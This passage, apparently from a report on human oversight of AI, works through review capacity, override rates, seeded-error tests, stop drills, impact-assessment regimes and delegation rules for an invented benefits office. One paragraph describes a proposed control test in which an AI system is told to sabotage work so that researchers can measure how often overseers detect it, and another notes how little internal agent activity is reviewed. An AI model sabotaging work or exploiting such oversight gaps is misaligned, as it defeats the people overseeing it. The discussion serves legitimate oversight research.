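Careful review of a random selection catches fewer errors than a hurried look at everything, because 70 of the errors are in drafts that nobody opens. Careful review catches more only if the office can predict where the errors are, but the predictions don't have to be very accurate. At 90% detection, careful review of 600 drafts would beat the hurried check if those drafts contained 45 errors, and a random selection of 600 would contain 30.

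If the office wants no more than ten wrong decisions to go out each week, its reviewers have to catch 90 errors. With the same capacity, the three methods fall short of that target by 50, 63 and 27 errors. Giving every draft 12 minutes would meet the standard but take 400 hours. The office would have to find another 280 hours, accept more wrong decisions, or delegate less of the drafting.

A better drafting tool would also help. If it halved the errors in every part of the workload, half as many would get past reviewers, provided the reviewers stayed equally attentive. But they may become less attentive as the tool improves. Sterz and colleagues point out that automation bias is especially likely with a reliable system, because it is rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks when the system is nearly always right.

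How the office chooses which drafts to review also needs oversight. It might pick refusals, irregular incomes and households with lodgers, or let another program rank the drafts by risk. Either way, 1,400 decisions go out unread, and the task map should include the selection rule. Checking a random sample of the unread drafts would show whether the rule still works. In this example, about 2% of them (30) contain errors. Checking 100 a week would therefore find roughly two errors and take 20 of the 120 hours. Over ten weeks, the office would find enough errors to notice a new kind that its rule had missed. Selection matters even more inside frontier AI companies. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) estimates that people review less than 0.01% of the activity of these companies' internal AI agents.

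These figures don't distinguish a refusal that leaves a family unable to pay its rent from an error of two euros. An office should weight errors by their consequences, and may then prefer a method that catches fewer errors overall but more of the serious ones.

### Why the override rate is ambiguous

The calculation assumes that the office knows its reviewers' detection rate. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements*, expect tests of compliance with Article 14 to range from simple checklists to experiments that measure whether oversight works in a particular setting. Checklists are cheaper, and auditors already know how to use them. But an auditor can tick "reviewers can override the output" without learning whether reviewers override the outputs they should. Experiments can test this, but they require expertise in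 designing user studies, which a small office may lack.

The easiest number to collect is the override rate, the share of drafts that reviewers change or reject. It depends on three quantities:

override rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Here *e* is the share of drafts that are wrong, *d* is the share of wrong drafts that reviewers override, and *f* is the share of right drafts that they override by mistake. Very different combinations give the same result:

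| | Good software, careful reviewers | Poor software, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts out of 2,000 | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong drafts overridden | 18 | 15 |
| Right drafts overridden | 2 | 5 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong drafts that pass | 2 | 85 |

In both cases reviewers approve 99% of drafts, the same rate the office recorded for drafting decisions. A change in the rate is ambiguous too. If overrides fall from 5% to 1% after a software update, the drafts may have improved or the reviewers may have become less careful.

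Setting a target for overrides would make things worse. Under some policy guidance in Green's survey, a decision should count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. Suppose the office with good software responded by requiring reviewers to override 5% of drafts. They would have to change 100 a week when only 20 were wrong, so at least 80 of the changes would be to drafts that were already right.

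### Review time

Review time can reveal poor oversight but can't establish that oversight is good. If a tenancy agreement takes four minutes to read and the median review takes 70 seconds, most reviewers can't be reading all of it. But a reviewer who takes 12 minutes might have spent ten of them on the phone. Chan and colleagues, who propose software that tracks how researchers divide their working time, acknowledge that time is a poor measure of quality and that tracking misses mental effort. Tracking also raises privacy concerns, which the office could reduce by reporting times for the team as a whole and recording which documents reviewers open rather than everything on their screens.

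### Seeded errors

A seeded-error test measures the detection rate directly. The office places drafts with known errors in the normal flow of work and counts how many the reviewers catch. Similarly, airport security software adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of an ordinary bag, then displays a message telling the screener that it was a test. Clinical laboratories check their accuracy by analysing samples whose contents an outside organisation already knows.

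The best errors for the benefits office to seed are ones its software has really made. Invented errors may be too obvious, whereas a language model's own errors tend to be written as fluently as its correct conclusions. The set should cover different kinds of mistake, such as an outdated payslip, a lodger taken for a partner, and a wrong legal ground. Each seeded draft should belong to a fictional claimant, and the system should block it from going out even if a reviewer approves it. The office should also include some correct drafts for fictional claimants. Otherwise reviewers may learn that an unfamiliar name means an error, and the office won't learn how often they reject good work.

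If reviewers catch 20 of 50 seeded errors, the estimated detection rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 54%. This estimate is precise enough to tell an adequate review from a token one, but not to detect a small improvement. Reviewing 50 extra drafts at 3.6 minutes each takes three hours. The results are most useful when broken down by type of error, since reviewers who catch nearly every wrong sum may miss nearly every wrong conclusion about a household.

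Fifty seeds would raise the share of wrong drafts from 5% to about 7%. Reviewers who meet more errors may look harder, so the test may overstate how well they usually perform. Spreading the seeds over several weeks reduces this problem. Reviewers should know that the office runs such tests, but not which drafts are seeded. The office should use the results to improve training and screens before anyone uses them to judge individuals. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that training with system errors helps people identify them later, so showing reviewers the seeds they missed could also serve as training.

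Chan and colleagues propose a related test for AI companies, in which researchers instruct an AI system to sabotage work in a copy of the company's systems and measure what share of its attempts the overseers detect. Unlike tests that use ordinary seeded errors, this one covers deliberate misconduct. But because the setting is controlled, the test measures the capacity to oversee, and overseers may detect less in their daily work.

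Rates measured elsewhere are a weak substitute for a local test. The participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* overrode wrong AI advice about as often as the 40% assumed for the hurried review, but they were doing a different task, so the office could not use their rate to judge whether its caseworkers can spot a lodger.

### Counting the errors that got through

The office can also recheck decisions after they have gone out. Chan and colleagues recommend randomly sampling AI-generated work and recording how each item was reviewed, its defects, their severity and when they were found. The office could then compare the errors that remain after a quick look with those that remain after a full review.

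Suppose a senior caseworker rechecks 200 issued decisions and finds six wrong. At that 3% rate, the office issues about 60 wrong decisions a week, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 28 to 128. If the log records 40 errors corrected by reviewers in a typical week, they are catching about 40 of every 100. This method estimates the detection rate from real errors, in the proportions in which they occur, so the office doesn't have to plant any. The recheck takes 40 hours at 12 minutes a decision. The claimants affected have already received wrong letters by then, though the office can correct the errors it finds.

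A person rechecking a decision can find only the errors she can recognise. If she reads the approved decision first, its reasoning may persuade her as it persuaded the reviewer, so she should decide the claim from the documents before reading it. Chan and colleagues also warn that checks developed for human work may be worse at finding AI errors. For example, someone used to looking for arithmetic errors may not think to check whether a document cited in the decision exists.

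If more errors get through each month, the oversight gap has probably grown. The office can attribute this to the software's drafts, and conclude that demand for oversight has risen, only if the amount and quality of review stayed the same.

### Practising the stop

None of these tests shows whether anyone can halt the software when something goes badly wrong. Any team leader in the office may suspend drafting, but nobody has done so yet. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists ways to verify human oversight, including confirming that a person can take control at any time. The most direct way to confirm this is for a team leader to try suspending drafting.

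The head of claims could run an unannounced drill, telling a team leader to imagine that the software has begun treating every lodger as a partner. An observer would time how long she takes to find the right control, and check whether drafting stops and whether decisions that caseworkers have already approved still go out. At 2,000 decisions in a 37.5-hour week, about 53 go out every hour, so about 160 would go out if the halt took three hours.

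The drill also has to test what happens after the system stops. Article 14 refers to bringing the system to a halt "in a safe state", but for a benefits office, stopping the software is not necessarily safe. If payments depend on new decisions, a long halt could leave claimants without rent money. The office needs a list of urgent claims and enough people who can decide them by hand. If its six caseworkers have never written a decision without the software, the drill may show that the stop button works but that the office can't use it without leaving urgent claims undecided.

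A successful drill doesn't prove that the team leader would act in a real emergency. She has permission to cause a delay during a drill, but during normal work, with only a suspicion and a backlog of 300 claims, she may wait for more evidence. The office can make stopping easier by agreeing on a trigger beforehand, such as five similar errors in a day, and by promising not to penalize anyone for a false alarm.

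### The overseer's job

A poor result in these tests may be due more to the job than to the people doing it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on four workshops with experts in psychology and computer science. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches that used their judgement, such as concentrating on borderline cases or working out where the AI was likely to award points wrongly.

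Participants wanted to understand their role clearly, have insight into the AI's abilities and decisions, contribute meaningfully to the work, and have contact with other overseers. Faas and colleagues connect these wishes to research on work design, which finds that people need stimulation, mastery, autonomy, good relationships and tolerable demands. The workshops collected experiences and ideas, so they don't show that overseers with more satisfying jobs detect more errors. But the link is plausible, because a bored or resentful overseer is unlikely to keep the attention and intentions that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary.

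Some common work arrangements make it harder to review AI output well. A caseworker who has to issue 20 decisions a day and also look for errors must take time from one task to do the other. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI output quickly. Expecting to explain a decision may make a reviewer more careful, but having to justify only her rejections can make her review worse. A reviewer with nothing useful to do may start changing outputs just to feel needed.

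The benefits office could give reviewers the 600 riskiest drafts, remove the daily target during review hours, and ask for a short reason for approvals as well as rejections. Reviewers could decide some claims by hand each week to stay in practice, and meet to compare the errors they find. To test whether these changes help, the office could introduce them for half of the reviewers, chosen at random, and give both halves the same seeded errors.

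## Impact assessments before and during deployment

An impact assessment is a structured written judgement of how a system will affect people, made before or during the system's use. A benefits office that knows how many errors its reviewers catch, for example, must still judge whether the remaining errors are acceptable, given who suffers from them and how badly, before it can decide whether to use the software. Canada requires an impact assessment for federal systems that make or support decisions about people, and the European Union will require one from many public bodies. How much an organisation learns from an assessment depends on whether it examines a task or a whole system, whether it measures effects or collects opinions, and what has to happen after a bad result.

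### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canadian federal departments have had to comply with the Treasury Board's directive on automated decisions since April 2020. The directive applies even when an officer makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. A department therefore can't avoid the impact assessment by having an officer sign off, whereas US agencies can sometimes avoid the high-impact label that way. The directive doesn't bind municipalities, but anyone may reuse its impact assessment questionnaire.

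The current version, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Examples of what the questions cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Reasons for automating; effects on people with disabilities |
| System | 9 | 17 | What the system can do; who is accountable for it |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether it can explain its outputs; whether it keeps learning |
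| Decision | 1 | 8 | The kind of decision it makes or supports |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Rights, dignity, autonomy, health and income; how long effects last |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Personal information; steps to reduce bias |
| Total | 65 | 169 | |

Another 41 mitigation questions, worth 77 points, cover whom the department consulted and how it protects data quality, fair procedure and privacy. A department that earns at least 80% of these points (62 or more) may deduct 15% from its risk score.

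Suppose the benefits office assesses its fraud-flagging software, which scores 92 points for risk, or 54% of the maximum. (All of the office's figures in this section are invented.) That score puts the software in the third of four impact levels. With 62 mitigation points, the score falls to 78.2, or 46%, and the software drops to the second level.

The total is a rough guide to harm. Questions about data carry slightly more points than questions about effects on people, so a system that handles sensitive records can score highly even if its mistakes do little damage. Staff who don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but it can understate risk. An office that has never found out how long payments stay stopped after a mistake would pick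 the mildest answer, and could end up at a lower level than an office that had checked.

The questionnaire covers an automation project, which may contain several tasks. If the benefits office treated its six tasks as one project, its answer about how reversible the effects are would depend on whether the person filling in the form was thinking of a delayed letter or a stopped payment. A separate questionnaire for each task would avoid this problem but require 636 answers. The office could reasonably assess fraud flags, calculations and drafted decisions separately and group the rest.

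### What each level requires

The level determines which safeguards a department must have. The table uses the April 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

| Level | Score | Likely effects | Human involvement | Expert review | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none; reversible and brief | The system may decide alone | None | None |
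| II | 26–50% | Moderate; probably reversible and short-term | The system may decide alone | At least one expert | None |
| III | 51–75% | High; ongoing and hard to reverse | People intervene at specific points and make the final decision | At least one expert | Deputy head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | As for level III | At least two experts | Treasury Board |

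At levels II to IV, a department may publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts.

The boundary between levels II and III matters most for delegation, because no person has to make the decision at level II or below. In the fraud example, the 15% deduction moves the software from level III to level II. The office could qualify for the deduction with audit trails, consultations and privacy safeguards, without knowing how often the software's flags are wrong.

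The human decision required at level III may also be no more than a token signature, the weakness that Green criticised in similar policies.

The Government of Canada amended the directive in June 2025 and strengthened its provisions on testing and monitoring, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. An earlier consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the boundary between levels II and III. It proposed that staff at the lower levels take part in quality assurance and be able to override the system. It also proposed that departments record complaints, unexpected effects and overrides, and use them to correct problems. Together with rechecked decisions, these records could show where the system fails.

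Departments complete the questionnaire when they begin designing a system and again before they start using it, since the finished system may differ from the plan. They publish the second version and must then update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems that handle many cases or reach level III or IV. Departments can lower a system's level only through a new assessment, not by adding the safeguards that the level requires.

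### The EU's fundamental rights assessment

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, requires some organisations to complete an assessment before they first use a high-risk system of a kind listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The requirement applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and any organisation that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance.

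Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for benefits, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. This covers the office's entitlement calculations and probably its fraud flags. But a system that performs only a narrow procedural task can fall outside the high-risk category if it doesn't profile people. The software that sorts claims determines which families wait longest, yet it might need no assessment under this exception.

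The assessment has six required elements. The table shows two ways the office might complete them for fraud flagging, one using the supplier's manual and one using its own measurements.

| Required element | Answer from the manual | Answer with measurements |
|---|---|---|
| The process in which the office will use the system | Software flags claims for investigation | Software scores every claim overnight, and investigators see only those it flags |
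| Period and frequency of use | Continuous | 2,000 claims scored and about 60 flagged each week |
| People likely to be affected | Claimants | Claimants and their households; those with irregular incomes make 20% of claims but receive 50% of flags |
| Specific risks of harm | A flag may be wrong | Investigators found no fraud behind 85% of flags, or 90% where income was irregular |
| Human oversight | An investigator reviews each flag | In a test, investigators cleared 31 of 50 planted false flags |
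| Measures if harm occurs | Claimants may complain | Payment continues during an investigation; a named official answers complaints within five days |

The office could get most of these figures before deployment by running the software silently for eight weeks. Investigators would examine each flagged claim, but no payment would stop because of a flag. Suppose the software flags 240 of the 3,200 claims from households with irregular incomes and 240 of the 12,800 other claims. Investigators find fraud in 24 of the flagged claims in the first group and 48 in the second. The software has then wrongly flagged 6.8% of the claims from households with irregular incomes (216) but only 1.5% of the others (192). Households with irregular incomes are therefore 4.5 times as likely to face a mistaken investigation.

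The comparison is limited because investigators may miss fraud and nobody has examined the claims the software did not flag. Even so, it gives the office something definite to judge, unlike a general warning that a flag may be wrong. Article 27 requires the office to identify specific risks for particular groups, taking the provider's information into account, but does not require it to measure them. It also requires a description of the oversight measures, but an office could describe its reviewers without testing whether they catch errors.

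An organisation may also rely on an earlier assessment in similar cases, including one by the provider. This saves work, but a municipality could copy the assessment of a neighbour that uses the same software, even though the neighbour gives its caseworkers far more time. A task map would show the difference. The organisation must update the assessment if it considers any of the six elements out of date.

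The people affected are not guaranteed a part in the assessment. According to the European Commission's *Recital 96*, organisations "could involve" representatives of affected people, independent experts and civil society groups where appropriate. In an assessment of fraud flags, for example, a welfare advice centre might know that seasonal workers often submit payslips late, which the office's own staff could mistake for evasion.

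After finishing the assessment, the organisation notifies the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the EU AI Act, and submits a completed questionnaire. The EU's AI Office must provide the template for the questionnaire. Article 27 does not set a level of risk at which the organisation must abandon the system, although other laws may forbid what the assessment reveals.

### When the EU duties apply

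These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Those rules, including the oversight duties in Article 14, now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, the only ones Article 27 covers, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendments took effect three days after their publication on 24 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), an article by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

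The Omnibus also lets organisations refer to a data protection impact assessment, which EU privacy law already requires for high-risk uses of personal data, instead of repeating the same material. This is sensible as long as they notice what that assessment leaves out. For example, an assessment focused on who can see a payslip might not cover the effects of software misreading it.

The European Union also exempts older systems if their type and model was lawfully on the market before the rules apply and its design does not change significantly, but the Act's 2024 text required public authorities to bring such systems into line by 2 August 2030. A benefits office that bought its software early could therefore use it for years before it had to comply, although it is free to do the assessment now.

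### Evaluations that involve workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers companies that organise work through an app or website, such as ride-hailing and delivery platforms. Article 10 requires them to evaluate, at least every two years, how individual decisions that automated systems make or support affect the people who work through the platform. Workers' representatives must take part and receive the results. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

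Because this evaluation focuses on individual decisions, it is closer to the level of the task. For example, a delivery platform's software might assign orders, rate couriers and recommend whose account to suspend. An assessment of the whole system might conclude that it treats couriers equally on average. An evaluation of suspensions could find that most of them follow late deliveries from two restaurants with slow kitchens, a pattern that couriers would already know about but the company's engineers might not.

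If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination at work, or decisions that infringed workers' rights, the directive also requires the platform to take steps to prevent such decisions in future, including, if appropriate, changing the system or no longer using it. Separately, only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. The directive does not prescribe measurements, however, so a platform and its workers' representatives could lack the figures to settle a disagreement about whether a risk is high.

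Caseworkers and claimants in the benefits office would not have these rights, because the office isn't a labour platform, but it could still adopt the practice. Caseworkers can see when a target of 20 drafts a day leaves no time to read the file, and a manager completing a form alone may not mention the target.

### Two voluntary methods

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted its HUDERIA method in 2024 to help organisations assess how an AI system could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A team studies the context in which people will use the system, consults those it may affect, and rates the possible harms by their scale, scope, reversibility and probability. The team then plans how to reduce those harms and revisits the assessment as circumstances change. HUDERIA gives affected people a larger role than Article 27 of the EU AI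 Act does, but organisations don't have to use it.

ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard from 2025, offers guidance on when to assess an AI system, whom to involve and how to document the results. It covers the effects of both intended use and foreseeable misuse on individuals, groups and society. It contains no binding requirements, so its value depends on how seriously an organisation takes the assessment.

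| Instrument | What it examines | Evidence | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's assessment | An automation project and the decision it supports | Mostly staff answers; the directive separately requires testing and monitoring | Stricter safeguards and, at level IV, Treasury Board approval |
| Article 27 | An AI system within an organisation's processes | Descriptions; no required measurements | A plan for dealing with harm and a notice to the authority |
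| Platform Work Directive | Automated decisions about individual workers | An evaluation with workers' representatives; no set measures | Steps to prevent a recurrence, which may include ending use |
| HUDERIA | An AI system in its context | Consultation and structured ratings | A voluntary mitigation plan |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | An AI system and its foreseeable uses | Documented judgement | Left to the organisation |

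### Whether an assessment changes anything

Critics of impact assessments suspect that organisations fill in the forms after they have already decided to use a system, and one Canadian example gives this some support. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a model in the employment insurance programme explain that the model ranks recalculations so that officers can first handle those with the greatest effect on claimants or on the programme. Asked how it will confine the system to the needs it has identified, the department begins by stressing adherence to the Treasury Board's guidelines and describing the approval process. Compliance is worth confirming, but it doesn't explain what would stop managers from later using the same ranking to decide which claimants deserve suspicion.

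A single answer can't show how departments generally behave. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024) reports that by August 2024, Canada's employment and transport agencies, its veterans department and its federal police had all assessed systems. The team responsible for the questionnaire had revised its criteria and scoring several times, and called it a work in progress. These are signs of a functioning procedure, but they don't establish whether it made claimants better off.

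Large companies disclose much less. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) checked public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900 to see whether each company acknowledged any of 24 AI risks, with or without describing a response. Among the 100 largest, 32% acknowledged none. The researchers estimate that 62% of the 1,000 largest acknowledged none (95% confidence interval 54% to 70%).

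Five risks made up over half of all acknowledgements: discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks, fraud and scams, loss of privacy, and the devaluation of human creativity. Loss of human agency, another of the 24 risks, was not among them. Companies were no more likely to acknowledge risks that experts considered companies in their role especially responsible for addressing.

These results are based on what companies disclose, which Saeri and colleagues point out can understate or overstate how they manage risk. They invited 178 companies to correct errors or supply missing documents, and 16 responded. An outsider who wants to know whether a large employer has assessed the effects of delegation on its staff will often find no public documents about it.

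Mandatory disclosure can change behaviour in other fields. Saeri and colleagues cite research on British listed companies, which cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after the government required them to report emissions. But companies can measure emissions in tonnes and compare them from year to year, while a rating such as "moderate impact on autonomy" is much harder to compare. This is another reason to include error rates and appeal results in an assessment.

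In Amsterdam, testing did change a deployment. The city developed a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation, over the objections of an advisory council that included benefits recipients. An early version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than others, so the developers reweighted its training data. When the city tried the reweighted model on real applications in 2023, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often instead. The city then abandoned the project, as MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reported in 2025. A form completed after the reweighting could truthfully have recorded that the developers had found and corrected a bias. The new bias appeared only when the city ran the model on live applications and counted its mistakes.

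## Using a task map to set limits on delegation

Amsterdam had to choose between using Smart Check and dropping it. An office with a task map can set narrower limits by allowing software to do one task, barring it from another and attaching conditions to a third. To do this consistently, the office needs rules for using its records and measurements to decide what software may do.

### Four ratings and a tier

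Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, proposes such rules for teams that share their work with AI. HAIF stands for Human–AI Integration Framework. A team gives each task four ratings:

- Structure: how well defined the inputs, constraints and expected result are (low, medium or high).
- Verifiability: how feasible it is to check the result (low, medium or high).
- Consequence of error: from an internal mistake that someone can correct (low) to legal, financial, safety or reputational harm (high).
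- Demonstrated capability: the quality the team has seen from the AI system on this type of task (unproven, emerging, established or mature).

The ratings determine how far the team may delegate. At tier 1, a person does the work with AI support. At tier 2, the AI system produces the result and a person reviews all of it before it goes out. At tier 3, results go out without prior review and people check a sample afterwards, starting at 20% if the team has no error records. At tier 4, the system works alone within set limits, while people handle exceptions and audit it occasionally. Nobody may use AI for an "AI-restricted" task.

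| Structure, verifiability and capability | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, high, mature | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 |
| High, high, established | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| High, medium, established | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium, medium, established | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium, medium, emerging | Tier 2 | Tier 1 | AI-restricted |
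| Low structure or low verifiability | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | AI-restricted |
| Unproven capability | Tier 1 (pilot) | Tier 1 (pilot) | AI-restricted |

The benefits office might rate three of its tasks as follows. (All of the office's ratings and figures in this section are invented.)

| Task | Structure | Verifiability | Consequence | Capability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting claims | High | High | Low | Mature | Tier 4 |
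| Calculating entitlement | High | High | High | Established | Tier 2 |
| Flagging suspected fraud | Any | Low | High | Any | AI-restricted |

The first two results match what the office already does. Software sorts the claims on its own, and a caseworker approves each calculation, although this counts as tier 2 only if she really checks it. The office would have to stop using the software for fraud. Verifiability is low there because nobody investigates the claims that the software passes over, and because whether a claimant meant to deceive is a matter of judgement. A better record on other measures would not change the result.

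### What the matrix leaves out

None of the four ratings covers human autonomy. Suppose caseworkers can no longer move a claim up the queue, even when the claimant is about to be evicted. Sorting would still be in tier 4, because its structure, verifiability and capability are the same and most errors only delay a claim. An office that considered autonomy could lower the tier, or keep it and let caseworkers move claims. The second option is probably better, since nobody objects to the software sorting the other claims.

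The matrix also has no rating for review capacity. At tier 2, checking 2,000 calculations a week for four minutes each would take 133 hours, but the matrix would still give tier 2 if the office had only 100 hours. Elsewhere, Bara requires a team to lower the tier at once if it lacks the capacity to check the work. But a lower tier usually requires more human work. If caseworkers need five minutes to do a calculation themselves, tier 1 could take up to 167 hours. Bara says the team should then adjust its plan and keep the checks. A software team can postpone a feature, but a benefits office can't turn claimants away, so it would need more staff or a simpler calculation.

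The rules for high-consequence tasks are also circular. An unproven system may not do these tasks, but a system can improve its rating only through evidence gathered at lower tiers. Taken literally, the rules would prevent any software from ever qualifying to calculate entitlements. The office could avoid this problem with a silent run like the one for fraud flags, which would let the software build a record before it affects anyone.

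*A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) sorts tasks by risk and complexity, and lets the preferences of the people involved override efficiency. A parent may want to read a bedtime story even if software could do it, and a claimant may want to hear from a person that their claim was refused. For tasks that are both risky and complex, the paper recommends that a person lead while the AI system criticises their reasoning. For example, an investigator could write down why she suspects a claimant, and the software could list innocent explanations she has missed.

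The HAIF matrix would rule out using AI this way in fraud work, but doing so seems less dangerous than letting software choose the suspects. Afroogh and colleagues go further and see no justification for ever leaving AI out completely. That is hard to reconcile with healthcare research they cite, in which avoiding AI was sometimes the best option for patients at intermediate risk.

### Dividing a task until someone can check it

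Tomašev and colleagues respond to low verifiability differently, with a rule they call "contract-first decomposition". An organisation may delegate a task only if someone can check the result precisely. If the result is too subjective, costly or complex to check, the organisation keeps dividing the task until every part can be checked with an available method, such as an automated test. It can assign some of the parts to people.

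The benefits office could divide fraud flagging like this:

| Part of the task | How to check it | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| List differences of over €50 a month between payslips and tax records | Recalculate the difference | Software |
| Find claims that share a bank account | Compare the account numbers | Software |
| Ask the claimant to explain a difference | Compare the letter with the listed difference | Software drafts, a caseworker sends |
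| Judge whether the explanation is credible | No precise check | An investigator |
| Decide whether to open an investigation | No precise check | An investigator |

The software now finds facts, and people decide what the facts mean. This is more useful than a ban, because an investigator would take far longer to compare 2,000 claims with tax records by hand.

However, every part can pass its check while the process as a whole goes wrong. Seasonal workers' incomes vary from month to month, so an accurate list of differences would include many of these workers. Investigators working from that list might then open most of their cases against seasonal workers, even though the software made no errors. The office would still have to check who ends up under investigation. Tomašev and colleagues propose the rule for networks of AI agents and report no experiments with it.

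### Keeping some work for practice

Both proposals also reserve for people some work that AI could do. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a delegation system should "perhaps occasionally" assign tasks to people to maintain their skills, accepting a small loss of efficiency. Without this practice, a person might be able to delegate a task but not judge the result. For junior staff, they propose software that tracks each person's progress, assigns work slightly beyond their current ability, and withdraws its help as they improve. Bara requires people to periodically do every type of task at tier 2 or above without AI.

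Suppose each of the office's 20 caseworkers decides four claims a week from beginning to end without the software, at 30 minutes a claim. That would take 40 hours a week, or about 5% of their combined working time. The office should choose most of the claims at random, because a caseworker who practises only on difficult ones won't learn what an ordinary claim looks like. The six who have never written a decision unaided could start with simpler claims and do more of them.

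Practice can also show how often caseworkers and the software are each right when they differ, if the software processes the same 80 claims without showing caseworkers its results and a senior colleague settles the disagreements. Neither proposal includes a trial of how much practice is needed to preserve a skill, so four claims a week is a guess. The office could test it by giving half of its caseworkers twice as many.

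### How much autonomy the available review can support

Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, replaces some of these judgements with a calculation. Review improves accuracy by correcting some of the errors in the outputs that people check. The smallest share of outputs they must review to reach a target is therefore

review share = (target accuracy − accuracy before review) ÷ (error rate before review × detection rate)

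In the paper's example, a system is right 55% of the time, and reviewers catch 65% of the errors they see. To reach the target of 80% accuracy, reviewers would have to check 0.25 ÷ (0.45 × 0.65), or about 85%, of all outputs.

The benefits office can use the formula to limit how much it delegates. Before review, 95% of the software's drafts are right, and careful reviewers catch 90% of the errors. If the office wants 98% of decisions to be right, it must review two-thirds of the drafts. Since it has time for 600 careful reviews a week, it can let the software draft 900 decisions and have caseworkers write the other 1,100. With a target of 99.5%, it could delegate only 600.

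If hurried reviewers catch only 40% of errors, the formula gives a review share of 150% for the 98% target. Even if they checked every draft, only 97% of decisions would be right. Azevedo concludes that nobody should delegate a task under these conditions. The organisation has to improve the software or the review, or divide the task into parts that the system can do well enough.

Azevedo also estimates how long a system can run before people have to intervene, by dividing the margin above the target by the rate at which quality declines. If the office could achieve 98.6% accuracy against a target of 98%, and accuracy fell by 0.1 percentage points a month, it would have six months before it had to intervene. The full formula first subtracts a penalty for complexity, which in the paper's simulations was about two percentage points for each additional choice between two equally likely routes.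 At that rate, one extra choice would use up the office's whole margin, so the office would need its own estimate of the penalty before relying on the result.

The paper also warns of "masking", in which good review hides a decline in the system being reviewed. If the software's accuracy fell from 95% to 90% and reviewers checked every draft carefully, the accuracy of issued decisions would fall only from 99.5% to 99%. The software would be making twice as many errors, but a manager who looked only at the issued decisions might still grant it more authority. In one simulation, basing the system's authority on corrected results gave it 36% too much. The office should therefore save each draft before anyone edits it and measure accuracy on the originals.

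The formula assumes that every output is either right or wrong, that errors are independent, and that the detection rate is constant. It also assumes that reviewers never change a right answer to a wrong one, although real reviewers sometimes do. Azevedo checked the theory against simulations built on the same assumptions and applied it to a partly realistic software project, but did not test it in a working organisation.

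The paper's separate formula for dividing work between types of task is harder to accept. It delegates the most work where a system is right about 75% of the time. Before any caps, a system that was right 95% of the time would get only about 64% as much work, because review would find fewer errors in its output. A benefits office would normally want to delegate more where accuracy is higher, so the formula for the review share is more useful.

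### Reserved decisions and approvals

A reserved decision is one that an organisation commits to leaving to humans. Unlike a task at a low tier, it stays with them however well software performs. The office might reserve the decision to stop a family's payments even if software made fewer mistakes than caseworkers, because it wants a person to answer for the decision and hear the claimant's side. Some laws already reserve decisions for humans. In the EU, for example, a human must decide whether to close a platform worker's account.

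An entry that reads "A human decides whether to stop payments" would allow a manager to approve 60 names from a list in two minutes. A better entry would specify who decides, which documents she must read, what the software may contribute, and who can lift the reservation. The office could let the software calculate how much rent the family owes but not let it recommend an outcome. Bara's AI-restricted category is stricter because it also excludes AI from the preparation.

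For everything else, the office can set approvals by action instead of by task. Tomašev and colleagues recommend standing permissions for routine actions that people can reverse. For high-stakes actions, they recommend granting permission only when the agent needs it and only for the duration of the task, with human approval where appropriate. An agent that collects missing papers could then have standing permission to read the claim file. Its permission to query the tax office about one claimant would end when the answer arrives, and it would need a caseworker's approval to send a letter that sets a deadline for closing the claim.

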